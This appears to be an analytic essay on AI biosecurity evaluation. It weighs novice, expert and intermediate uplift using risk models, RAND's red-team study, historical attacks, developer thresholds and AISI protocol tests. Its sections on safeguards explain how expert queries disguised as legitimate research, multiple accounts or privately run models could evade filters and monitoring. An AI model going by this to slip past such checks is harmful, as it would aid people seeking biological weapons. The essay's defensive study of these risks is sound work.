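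Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates. Their median figures were somewhat lower, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. The specialists alone expected deaths to rise only from 5,000 to 7,000. All eleven reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their broad agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

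### Would novices fail anyway?

Better advice in the laboratory may not help a novice who can't obtain the materials or release the result. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* pictures each actor on a ladder. AI can add some of the missing rungs, but gaps remain. If one of those gaps can't be crossed, the number of people who reach it doesn't matter.

The historical record suggests that most lone attackers, but not all, fail outside the laboratory. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. The true rates may be lower, because successes are easier to discover than abandoned attempts, and success here means obtaining an agent, not using it. Between about a fifth and three quarters of lone attackers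 also reveal something about their plans, depending on the study.

The specialists disagree about how much difficulty delivery adds. Some pointed out to Righetti that Aum Shinrikyo failed when it tried to spray a biological agent, while others doubted that delivery would add much difficulty when an agent can spread by itself. Chemical agents can't spread by themselves, so novices planning a chemical attack, whom Righetti's model doesn't cover, are more likely to fail at this stage.

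By his figures, if the biologists' estimates stay the same, the share of less trained people who overcome the practical obstacles would have to fall from 26% to below about 4% before biologists accounted for most of the added risk, as the objection requires. A rate that low is possible. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median specialist thought only 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the necessary genetic material, even without mandatory screening of orders, and they would face other obstacles too.

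Righetti treats that 10% as too low for his purposes because the question covered all graduates. Anyone who succeeds in the laboratory today is probably unusually able or determined, and so more likely to complete the remaining steps. This reasoning weakens if AI improves enough to help ordinary people complete the laboratory work, because those who reach the next stage will be less exceptional and should fail there more often. Righetti recognises this and assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets it. If AI helped a lot with laboratory work but little with planning, his estimate of the risk from novices would be too high.

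Those who put novices first can reply that small changes matter when many people are involved. In the invented example, a novice's chance of success is still only one in a thousand with AI, yet the group as a whole adds 0.9 attacks. This reply is sound if the one-in-a-thousand chance covers every stage of an attack. If it covered only the laboratory work, and nine in ten of the successful novices then failed at delivery, the group would add only 0.09 attacks. The experts would then add more than the novices, even if half of the experts also failed at delivery.

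Small changes in success rates are also very hard to detect. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.1% would take a trial with many thousands of participants, which no laboratory could run. Researchers can look for larger effects on easier tasks, as trials with novices have begun to do, but they have to infer what those effects mean for a complete attack. Finding no uplift in a small trial would not rule out a change large enough to matter across a whole population.

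The weakest part of the case for putting novices first is its assumption about harm. Righetti gives every group the same chance of starting an epidemic and the same death toll if it does, but his reviewers thought the chance would differ between groups. With his other estimates unchanged, AI would add more harm through the biologists than through less-trained people if a biologist's release did more than about seven times as much damage. He also considers a scenario in which AI helps people find more dangerous viruses. Expected deaths then rise from 14,000 to about 52,000 a year, although the number of people able to carry out an attack stays the same.

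## The case for putting expert uplift first

Other specialists think the focus on novices is a mistake, especially for people worried about attacks large enough to threaten humanity as a whole. In 2026 Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that testers must not measure novice uplift at the expense of expert uplift. An article in Time called the field "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus, and said that states and terrorist groups get too little attention. These specialists argue that experts will be able to exploit a better model before novices can, and could do more damage with it.

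### Why experts might benefit first

An expert knows what to ask the model, has a fair chance of noticing a wrong answer before spending a month on it, and has the practical skill, and often the equipment, to act on a correct one. A novice can fail at any of these points.

Suppose an attack requires ten skills. An expert lacks two of them, and a novice lacks nine, including the expert's two. As models improve, they supply the missing skills one at a time. The expert can carry out the attack once a model supplies both missing skills, but the novice needs all nine. Until then, the novice may have gained more skills from the model than the expert did and still be unable to carry out the attack. As long as novices lack every skill that experts lack, and the model helps both equally well, novices can't become capable before experts do.

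If a company waited for novices to succeed in a trial before strengthening its safeguards, experts would therefore already have had the same help for some time. According to Moulange, AI companies justified their focus on novices by arguing the opposite, that people with doctorates were too good to gain much and novices would benefit first. He compares biology with programming, where AI coding tools help software engineers far more than people who have never written code. He also suspects that companies focused on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit.

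In practice the warning may come earlier than this suggests. Moulange acknowledges that many companies have already strengthened their safeguards without definitive evidence of novice uplift, because they couldn't rule it out. The invented example also leaves out experts who already have all ten skills. A model might make those experts faster, but they could already do the work without it.

Experts are also harder to study than novices. A researcher can assign novices at random to two groups and expect the groups to be similar, but experts vary more, from newly qualified biologists to professors with twenty years in virology. One solution is a crossover trial, which compares each expert's performance with and without a model. Each expert does one task with internet search alone and a different task of similar difficulty with a model, and half of them start with the model so that practice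 doesn't favour either condition. However, it is hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult for people with different specialities.

### The expert's pathway

The simplest benefit for an expert is speed. Moulange knows of doctoral students who, when an experiment fails, ask a chatbot instead of waiting for a monthly meeting with their professor. An attacker who works faster leaves less time for somebody to notice. This evidence is anecdotal, and Moulange knows of no regular survey of how much AI helps leading scientists, although some tests have found gains among people with doctorates.

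Help outside the expert's speciality could matter more than speed, because it can make a project succeed that would otherwise have failed. Moulange's example is a specialist in bacteria who wants to work with viruses. Troubleshooting advice would help, but he thinks an AI agent that could run the relevant software would help much more, because the specialist wouldn't have to learn it. The specialist would also have less need for accomplices, who are hard to find because most people refuse to help make a biological weapon.

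The most serious possibility is an agent worse than any already known. Moulange rejects the common saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist, since people have improved on nature in many other fields. He cites researchers who used an AI model to design new viruses that infect only bacteria. Some of the designs worked, and he says they performed better than the best natural ones. States have also gone beyond nature without AI. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the Soviet programme developed agents that were more virulent and harder to treat. But the same article reports no evidence that any state programme directly tried to develop a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence.

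These examples show that teams of experts in large programmes and professional laboratories can sometimes do better than nature, which is weak evidence that one expert with a chatbot could. Moulange and his interviewer expect AI to mainly help states and perhaps the best academic laboratories on the hardest projects, because nobody else is close enough to succeeding. AI would more plausibly help a trained person working alone by speeding up their work and assisting with neighbouring fields.

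### Questions that look like legitimate research

Safeguards may also work less well against experts. AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters to detect them. A novice may have to ask for the whole procedure, which makes the purpose fairly obvious, but an expert can ask about one technical problem in it, in the same words a vaccine developer would use. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, says in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that it takes only "a very small tweak" to get from gene therapy to a more harmful virus.

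Even a good filter would burden many scientists to stop one attacker. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model, one of them is planning an attack, and the filter blocks 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would probably stop the attacker, but it would also block about 1,000 honest scientists. If the attacker asks the same questions as honest researchers, the filter can't block 90% of the attacker's questions without also blocking 90% of those questions from everyone else. Refusing that much would be hard to defend. The aim of a report from Harvard's Belfer Center is to find rules that reduce catastrophic risk without slowing legitimate biomedical work, and a filter like this would slow that work.

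One response is to give verified scientists fuller access and everyone else a more restricted model. This would spare most researchers the refusals while keeping the restrictions on novices. But if experts pose the greatest danger, as this view holds, it would give the most help to the most dangerous people. Suppliers have a similar problem. Righetti considers biologists with doctorates more likely than other people to overcome practical obstacles such as the screening of DNA orders, partly because they can give a more convincing reason for their work.

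It is uncertain how often real filters miss a malicious expert. Jha was talking about biology in general, so his remark supports only the premise that harmful and beneficial work can look alike. A company that watches an account for several months might see a pattern that no single question reveals, though an expert could avoid that by using several accounts or running a downloaded model privately. The argument is stronger against filters that judge one request at a time than against safeguards in general.

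### Few experts, and fewer willing ones

The obvious objection to putting expert uplift first is that there are so few experts. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares the biological risk from a few powerful actors with the risk from many weak ones. It models an attack as a series of independent steps and assumes that more powerful actors are rarer but more likely to succeed at each step. In this model, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor unless the attack has only a few steps, in which case weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

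Invented numbers show why. Suppose that weaker attackers succeed at each step half the time and stronger attackers 90% of the time.

| | People who try | Chance at each step | Successful attacks if there are ten steps | Successful attacks if there are three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker attackers | 1,000 | 50% | 1.0 | 125 |
| Stronger attackers | 10 | 90% | 3.5 | 7.3 |

Stronger attackers are a hundred times less numerous in the model, but their advantage multiplies with each step, enough to outweigh their smaller numbers over ten steps but not over three. So if AI takes over whole steps, the balance could move from experts towards novices. The model's "powerful" actors also include governments, which have money and staff as well as knowledge, so a single scientist with a doctorate may fall between the weaker and stronger attackers.

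Experts also rarely seem to want to carry out biological attacks. People from more than 30 Swiss life-science institutes took part in the project behind *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, and most rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some pointed out that the tools had been available for years, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 were the only large-scale case to have come out of research. A forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, explains the rarity of bioterrorism differently, arguing that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and that poorly resourced attackers therefore account for most of the risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly observes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise.

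However, in the survey that Righetti used, both the specialists and the superforecasters thought that biologists with doctorates were orders of magnitude more likely than other people to try to start an epidemic. Righetti assumed a factor of ten compared with STEM graduates and thought some of the forecasts were unreasonably high. With his other estimates unchanged, biologists would account for most of the risk that AI adds if they were more than about 70 times as likely to try as STEM graduates are today.

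The historical record makes a factor of 70 hard to believe. That factor would imply about one attempt every three years among the 150,000 biologists, or roughly ten between 1993 and 2024. Righetti found only about two people with any STEM degree who might have tried to start an epidemic in that period. Some attempts never become public, but for a factor of 70 to be right, most of the ten would have to be missing from the record.

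Willingness may matter less in a large programme, because the people doing the work needn't know what it is for. Moulange says many scientists in the Soviet programme believed they were working on vaccines. A weapon can also cause harm without anyone deciding to use it. Axios reports that Jha worries more about an accidental release from a deliberate programme than about a state choosing to attack. However, both points are about organisations, and neither is a reason to think a lone expert is more likely to attack.

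Scientists face a further obstacle that a novice in a garage does not, because they usually work among colleagues who could recognise a suspicious experiment. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists at a major research institution, describes international guidance that scientists should watch for risks and act on them without supervision. This may not work well everywhere. Only one of the Swiss institutes reportedly had specific guidelines on responsible behaviour, although participants said their ordinary safety rules covered many of the same issues.

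### The anthrax letters of 2001

The anthrax letters are the best-known case of an attack attributed to an expert. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and sickening 17. The Justice Department closed its investigation in February 2010, having concluded that Bruce Ivins, one of the country's leading anthrax researchers, acted alone. Ivins had worked at the country's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him.

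If the investigators were right, the case shows that a respected scientist can have both the skill and the intent to carry out an attack, and that working among other experts doesn't necessarily prevent one. Ivins would presumably have qualified for any scheme that gave verified scientists fuller access to a model. If he was responsible, he killed more people than all other biological terrorists between 1970 and 2019 combined.

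But Ivins didn't need AI, because he had decades of experience with the agent and a supply of it at work. A chatbot might have saved him time, but it is hard to see what skill it would have added. So although his case is good evidence that experts can be dangerous, it is poor evidence that AI makes them more so. A better example for prioritizing expert uplift is Aum Shinrikyo's Seiichi Endo, who had scientific training and still failed, partly at problems a model might help with.

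The sender also may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. The Washington Times (2008) reported that investigators thought Ivins's declining mental health and a wish to show the importance of his anthrax vaccine might explain the letters, but added that nobody would ever know for sure. Someone with that motive would have little use for a more destructive weapon, whether or not AI helped to make it.

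The small number of people with access helped the investigators. The Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation, Harvard Poll Questions Public's Preparedness for Anthrax Attack* (2010) reports that they traced every scientist who could have obtained anthrax from Ivins's supply. Even so, the investigation took more than eight years and 9,100 interviews on six continents. Being one of few suspects might deter an expert who wants to escape punishment, but it did not prevent this attack.

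### How much worse an expert's attack would have to be

Because novices greatly outnumber experts, the case for putting experts first depends heavily on harm per attack. On Righetti's figures, AI raises the number of releases by biologists from about 0.006 to 0.012 a year, and the number by everyone else from about 0.002 to 0.045. Biologists' releases would therefore have to be about seven times as harmful as other people's, with or without AI, for the added releases by biologists to do more harm overall.

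The bar is lower if AI itself makes biologists' attacks worse. The harm that AI adds is then:

**(releases with AI × harm with AI) − (releases without AI × harm without AI)**

If all releases would be equally harmful without AI, and AI multiplies the harm of a biologist's release but leaves everyone else's unchanged, then AI adds more harm through biologists than through everyone else once the multiplier exceeds about four, because 4 × 0.012 − 0.006 is roughly 0.042. The required multiplier falls from seven to four because AI would also worsen the attacks biologists would have carried out anyway.

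A factor of four is large but not absurd. It could come from doubling both the chance that a release causes an epidemic, to 40%, and the average death toll, to 5 million. Each of those values lies within Righetti's 90% range for known viruses. An expert might achieve this by choosing or modifying an agent better than a novice could, without inventing anything radically new. This applies less to chemical weapons and to biological agents that don't spread between people, because scientific knowledge matters less there than quantity and delivery.

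Novices would also have to remain unable to cause the extra harm. If a model helps an expert find a more dangerous agent and gives a science graduate the same answer, graduates' attacks become more harmful too, and how many graduates there are matters again. Moulange expects the gap between novices and experts to narrow. He told Transformer that people will soon put biological questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Experts would still be better at judging whether a design was any good and at making it in a laboratory. The case for putting experts first is strongest if those two skills remain hard to get from AI.

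## The case that two classes are too few

Judging a design's quality and making it in a laboratory are different skills, and many people have only one. A theoretical biologist may never have kept cells alive, and a technician who does so every day may never have planned an experiment. Neither is really a novice or an expert. A third view is that AI could help such intermediate actors the most, because they have some but not all of the relevant training, and that studies of only novices and experts will not show this. AISI's plan to look at "a range of users" is compatible with this view.

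### What "expertise" combines

A would-be attacker's chances depend on at least five things: knowledge of the subject, skill at the laboratory bench, skill with AI, money and equipment, and teammates. People tend to picture an expert as having most of these and a novice as having none. Knowledge, bench skill and access to equipment often go together because people acquire all three in university laboratories, but they don't necessarily come with skill in using AI.

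In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that getting the most scientific help out of a model is hard and error-prone, even for expert researchers who have used models a lot. An expert virologist who asks vague questions might therefore gain less than a student who uses a chatbot all day.

Computer crime provides similar evidence. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk users in "orchestration" rather than technical skill. Orchestration presumably means how well they coordinate AI tools and the steps of an attack. But hackers don't need laboratory skill, so this finding probably applies better to planning a biological attack than to producing the agent.

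Money and teammates can make up for some missing skills, but a rich amateur can't buy the experience needed to use the equipment, and each new recruit is another person who might go to the police.

Whether someone is a novice or an expert also depends on the task. Someone with a doctorate in plant genetics is an expert on crops but may be little better than a science graduate at growing a human virus.

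### Four intermediate actors

The table describes four kinds of intermediate actor. Its last column is inferred from what each actor lacks, not measured in trials.

| Actor | Already has | Main barrier that remains | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science graduate | Basic theory and the ability to read papers | Little laboratory practice, and difficulty telling why an experiment failed | Explain failures and fill gaps in theory, but not replace practice |
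| Laboratory technician | Bench skill and often access to equipment | Deciding what to do, and what to change when it doesn't work | Supply the planning and explanation that a senior scientist normally provides |
| Specialist from an adjacent field | Research training and bench skill | The methods and pitfalls of the new field | Explain those methods and run software the specialist hasn't learned |
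| Mixed team | Several of these skills, spread across its members | Secrecy, coordination and any skill that no member has | Stand in for a missing member, so that the team needs fewer people |

The graduate and the technician lack nearly opposite things. A chatbot can explain things to both, but the technician is much better placed to act on the explanation.

Science graduates account for most of the risk that AI adds in Righetti's model, mainly because there are so many of them. The model assumes that AI would raise their success in the laboratory from 1% to 11%. That average could mean that every graduate has an 11% chance, or that one in ten, perhaps those with some laboratory training, has a 65% chance and the rest have 5%. The total risk would be the same in both cases, but in the second, a trial that happened to recruit only engineers without laboratory training would find less than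 half the average effect.

There is some evidence that people with scientific training have already tried to misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that "scientific researchers" used the models to develop such weapons. WDBO, a Florida radio station, more cautiously refers to research that could have led to biological weapons. If the Examiner is right about the users' training, they weren't novices, but a "researcher" could be anyone from a master's student to a professor. The users Anthropic caught may also differ from any it missed.

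### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the main historical example of an attacker that doesn't fit either the novice or the expert class. The cult had plenty of money and members with scientific training, yet its biological attacks failed and it succeeded only with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. Neither class explains both results. But chemical attacks are probably easier, so the contrast can't show how much the members' skills mattered.

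In one of his failed projects, Seiichi Endo, who led the cult's biological work, was closer to a specialist from an adjacent field than to an expert. People who put expert uplift first can point to his graduate training, but it was in virology, and this project involved a bacterium and its toxin, which require different methods from viruses. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, attributes the failure of the cult's botulinum toxin attack on the Tokyo subway to a lack of understanding of the bacterium.

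If this account is right, a chatbot's help would have mattered most to someone between a beginner and an expert. A bacteriologist wouldn't have needed the explanation that Endo lacked, and a complete beginner would have needed much more. Even so, a group that had made one basic mistake may well have gone on to make others.

Aum's money could buy equipment, but a bacteriologist willing to help would have been much harder to find. A chatbot with weak safeguards removes the need to find one. A group with money and some training might therefore gain more from AI than either a beginner with no money or a professional weapons programme that already employs the right specialists.

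### RAND's mixed teams

The RAND study is also an early experiment on teams with different mixes of skills. Mouton and colleagues used language models from the summer of 2023, which were much weaker than current ones, so their results can't show how much today's models help. Their design is still useful because it treated biological knowledge and skill with AI as separate.

Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers. The suggested mix for each team was one strategist, at least one person with experience in biology and one with experience of language models. There were four scenarios: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to help its political allies, and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan of attack.

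In one scenario, the researchers added three teams that lacked the usual mix of experience. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third was very experienced with language models but not with biology or operations.

Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers then combined the biological and operational scores using a geometric mean:

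**viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)**

This formula penalises a plan that is good in one respect and bad in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave a viability of 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average. The penalty seems right for an attack, since an excellent delivery plan is useless without a working agent.

Across the 12 mixed teams, average viability was 3.52 with the internet alone and 3.30 with a language model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences between kinds of team were much larger. These are the viability scores in the scenario with the extra teams:

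| Team's experience | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: strategy, biology and language models | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Operations only | No team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Language models only | No team | No team | 5.24 |

Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a language model. This only weakly supports looking beyond two classes, because there were just one or two teams of each unusual kind. Every team without biological experience had a model, so the study can't show whether the models helped those teams. The operations-only teams might have done even worse with the internet alone.

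The score of 5.24 was the highest of all 15 teams, but the chat records suggest that skill with AI cannot replace training in biology. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's biological score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature, and found that its expertise in getting around safeguards made no difference. Only four specialists scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With half a point taken off, the team would still rank first in its scenario, but behind a mixed team that scored 5.11 in another.

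The result also makes it harder to sort people by a list of attributes. The ability to find and understand difficult papers seems to have helped this team most. A researcher can have that ability without training in the field, and nobody had used it to sort the participants.

### Whom the developers' thresholds describe

AI companies also use something close to two classes when they set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates non-novel weapons from novel ones, and the company calls the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its model assessments. The table follows version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

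| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What they could do with its help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works without human intervention | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat; the automated version also covers regulated threats |
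| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a non-novel weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |

OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background in biology, and so is much closer to the science graduate in the earlier table than to a novice in the ordinary sense. The same is true of the person in CB-1, so both companies have set their lower threshold around an intermediate actor. A trial that recruited people with no scientific education might therefore find no uplift even if the model had passed the High threshold. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* adds to the confusion by expressing concern about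 people with "minimal expertise", a phrase that could include someone with no technical background at all.

CB-2 describes something like a mixed team. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The team lacks a top specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and the model would reach the threshold if it could do that specialist's job. This description is more useful to a tester than the word "expert" because it specifies which gap the model has to fill.

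Anthropic has changed its description of this actor more than once. In March 2025, according to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, ConductAtlas' record of changes to the policy, shows that a later version referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026, Anthropic adopted the wording about replacing a specialist and, according to ConductAtlas, called it a clarification. A state programme and a privately funded team may differ greatly in secrecy, staff and purpose even if both employ experts.

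OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds cover models that help people with less training make known weapons, and their upper thresholds cover models that help people with more training make new ones. Aum Shinrikyo fits neither, because it had trained staff and money but was trying to make known weapons. A model that could have rescued Endo's project but was no use to a typical science graduate would not have reached OpenAI's High threshold or Anthropic's CB-1, nor would it have reached the upper thresholds, because the weapon wasn't new. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the High and Critical definitions as its second and third tiers, and it places a model that gives experts "minor uplift" in the lowest tier.

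This gap matters less for models that have already passed the lower threshold, since the resulting safeguards apply to most users whatever their training. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident about whether a model has reached CB-1, but it treats Claude Opus 5 as though it has. Anthropic also seems to consider trained people when it assesses known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, says an earlier model could save even experts substantial time, and lists this under CB-1. Still, a developer that followed the written definitions closely could miss a model that helped only people like Endo.

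### Outsourced and automated laboratory work

A person without bench skills may be able to pay someone else to do the work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, considers a novice who uses AI to design an experiment and then has trained staff or a "cloud laboratory" carry it out. A cloud laboratory takes orders remotely and uses robots for much of the work. The commentary argues that this would largely remove the practical barriers novices face in a laboratory. It describes the possibility as relatively unexplored and calls for a controlled experiment.

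One of the RAND teams showed why outsourcing is attractive. The team planned to have someone else provide its agent instead of producing it. Its biological score was slightly lower than that of the internet-only team in the same scenario (5.50 versus 5.75), but its operational score was much higher (4.75 versus 3.25) because it could concentrate on the rest of the plan. Its overall score of 5.11 was the best of the 12 mixed teams. However, this was only a plan, so no real supplier had to agree to it, and the judges considered that scenario the easiest biologically.

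An attacker who outsources work, unlike one who works alone, needs another organisation to accept the job. Its staff may ask who the customer is and what the work is for, and they keep records that investigators can use later. The attacker then needs money and credibility more than laboratory skill. This could favour a graduate with a job in biotechnology over a more knowledgeable person with no affiliation.

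Paying for laboratory work doesn't remove the need for judgement either. When an experiment fails, the laboratory may report only the result, and the customer has to decide what to change. A model that is good at troubleshooting could make that decision for a novice, though the novice would still be relying on advice they couldn't check.

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model connected to laboratory equipment that completes the whole process without human intervention. The user's knowledge and bench skill would then hardly matter compared with access to the model and the equipment, so there would be little point in distinguishing between novices and experts.

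In a small test of how far models can work alone on the design stage, Anthropic gave two models 24 hours and $10,000 to run a harmless protein-design project from start to finish. Claude Mythos 5 produced all 30 required designs. An early version of Claude Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs on its first try and none on its second. Three runs are little evidence of how often either model would succeed, and designing a protein is far from completing every stage of a weapon. But because the model worked alone, a user with no training could have obtained the 30 designs as easily as a professor.

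### Why testers keep two classes, and when that fails

Two classes are much easier to work with. Researchers can recruit novices by excluding anyone with laboratory experience, and experts by requiring a doctorate. A rule for people in between is harder to write, since a technician with ten years' experience and a new biology graduate might both qualify. Politicians and the public can also understand a finding about novices without learning how a laboratory divides its work.

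A trial quickly becomes impractical as researchers add classes, because each group gets smaller. If they divide 160 participants into two classes, then split each class by access to an AI model, each group has 40 people. Sorting participants as high or low on all five attributes would instead create 32 classes and 64 groups, with only two or three people in each, too few to measure the effect of AI access within a class.

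The two-class approach also works well if uplift changes steadily with training. If novices gain 10 percentage points, experts gain 20, and everyone else falls in between, then testing novices and experts gives the range for the whole population. Evaluators could tell whether a model was dangerous without also testing technicians.

Two classes are too few if uplift is greatest for people between novice and expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory task requires someone to make the right decisions and then carry them out by hand. An AI model raises anyone's chance of making the right decisions to at least 80%, but doesn't improve their manual skill. Multiplying the chances of completing each step gives the following chances of success.

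| Person | Right decisions, without AI → with AI | Carries them out correctly | Overall success, without AI → with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% → 80% | 5% | 0.5% → 4% | 3.5 |
| Science graduate with no laboratory practice | 60% → 80% | 5% | 3% → 4% | 1 |
| Laboratory technician | 10% → 80% | 90% | 9% → 72% | 63 |
| Expert | 90% → 90% | 90% | 81% → 81% | 0 |

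Researchers who tested only novices and experts would find that the model raised success rates by 3.5 percentage points for novices and not at all for experts, and they might conclude that it was fairly safe. They would miss the technicians, who go from usually failing to usually succeeding. Novices' success rate rises eightfold, as technicians' does, but a trial of realistic size probably wouldn't detect the increase. With 75 novices in each group, the researchers should expect about three successes with the model and fewer than one without it, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

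The example assumes that the model can't teach bench skills. If its coaching also raised novices' chance of doing the work correctly from 5% to 45%, their overall success would reach 36%, and a trial with novices would easily detect the change. Testing only novices and experts is most likely to miss uplift to people between them when a model is much better at giving advice than at helping people act on it.

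Researchers could address this gap without testing every combination of skills. They could recruit people who lack the skill the model is best at, which in this example means technicians. They could also describe their participants in more detail, including their laboratory experience and how often they use AI, which would help readers judge whom the results apply to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar reporting standard for automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities, under which developers would state which threat model a test is relevant to and how they chose the people they compared the model with.

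Adding a single "intermediate" class would not be enough. In the invented example, a class with equal numbers of graduates and technicians would gain an average of 32 points, although the graduates gained almost nothing and the technicians gained about 64.

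## Why testing moved to wet-lab troubleshooting

To help a technician or novice in the laboratory, a model has to work out why an experiment failed as well as recall facts. AISI gave some of its reasons for testing this skill in publications from 2024 and 2025.

### When knowledge stopped being the obstacle

According to the AI Security Institute, a model first outscored biologists with doctorates on the Institute's open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024. In 2022, models had scored about 40% below the biologists. The set has more than 280 questions, covering experiment design and laboratory techniques as well as general knowledge.

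Low scores on a knowledge test are reassuring, but once all the leading models pass, the test no longer shows which of them to worry about. If experts score 38% and two models score 55% and 60%, either model could answer many of a novice's factual questions. The five-point difference between them hardly matters if the novice then fails at the laboratory bench.

AISI hasn't said that it changed its tests because scores were rising, and rising scores can't have been the only reason. In February 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, was already describing coaching and troubleshooting as a key difference between language models and web search. In many of its comparisons, models and web search gave people broadly the same information, though models were sometimes faster. Unlike web search, models could also respond to a person's particular problem.

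A chatbot adds little uplift by repeating facts that are already online, but it can add more by advising someone on their own failed experiment, because no web page contains that advice. For example, someone whose home-made yoghurt has stayed runny can find a web page listing ten possible causes. A chatbot can ask how warm the kitchen was and how old the starter culture is, and cut the list to one or two.

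Early studies of people largely left out laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed four studies of whether language models help people gather information and plan an attack, and found no research connecting that help to later stages such as laboratory work. In December 2025, AISI summarized its own results by saying that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the support a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

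### Marking a laboratory protocol

In a December 2024 post subtitled *A Methodology for Evaluating Scientific Assistants*, Pencharz and colleagues described AISI's method for testing whether a model can write a protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. They argued that short questions show what a model knows but not whether it can plan well enough to guide someone through a complex experiment. Experts also invent the questions, so a real user might never need the answers. Uplift studies avoid both problems but are slow and expensive, and AISI wanted a cheaper substitute that a computer could mark.

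In the published example, which is harmless, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. An expert would need several hours to write a perfect answer, which would be about ten times as long as the answer to an ordinary test question.

A second AI model marks the instructions from 0 to 10 against a rubric of requirements written by experts. A mark below 5 means something essential is missing and the experiment would fail. To earn a given mark, the instructions have to meet the requirements for that mark and every lower one. An answer that omits one early requirement might therefore get 2 out of 10 even if the rest is perfect, so the marker also awards partial credit. It marks each answer ten times, and AISI uses the median.

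The marker judged 86% of the petunia protocols from o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to be feasible. Access to the web or to a selection of relevant papers made little difference to this model's results, which suggests that a lack of published information was no longer limiting its performance. But when human experts checked a small sample of supposedly feasible answers from the models AISI tested, they lowered the marks of more than 70% of them. A common fault was failing to name the exact piece of DNA that would carry the new gene into the plant, though Pencharz and colleagues wondered whether this requirement affected the chance of success. The 86% figure is probably too high, but nobody outside AISI can tell by how much, because the paper doesn't report how many answers fell below 5.

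The AI Security Institute later reported that in late 2024 models had begun to write feasible protocols for dual-use biology procedures, and that wet-lab work had confirmed the feasibility of a selection of them. It didn't say how many protocols were tested or who carried them out. If trained scientists did, their success shows that the instructions were sound, but a novice might still have failed to follow them successfully.

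Pencharz and colleagues saw a deeper problem with their method because a written plan leaves out the trial and error of real experiments. They expected troubleshooting failed experiments to be a major bottleneck, and they weren't sure that a good protocol score would predict success in a laboratory. This is the clearest reason AISI has published for testing troubleshooting separately.

### Troubleshooting with words and photographs

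AISI's chemistry and biology question sets include written troubleshooting questions about problems that are common in experiments. Its questions with images simulate a novice asking for help and build on the protocol tasks.

| Test | Experts' score | When models reached the mark |
|---|---|---|
| All biology questions | 38% | Beat experts in early 2024 |
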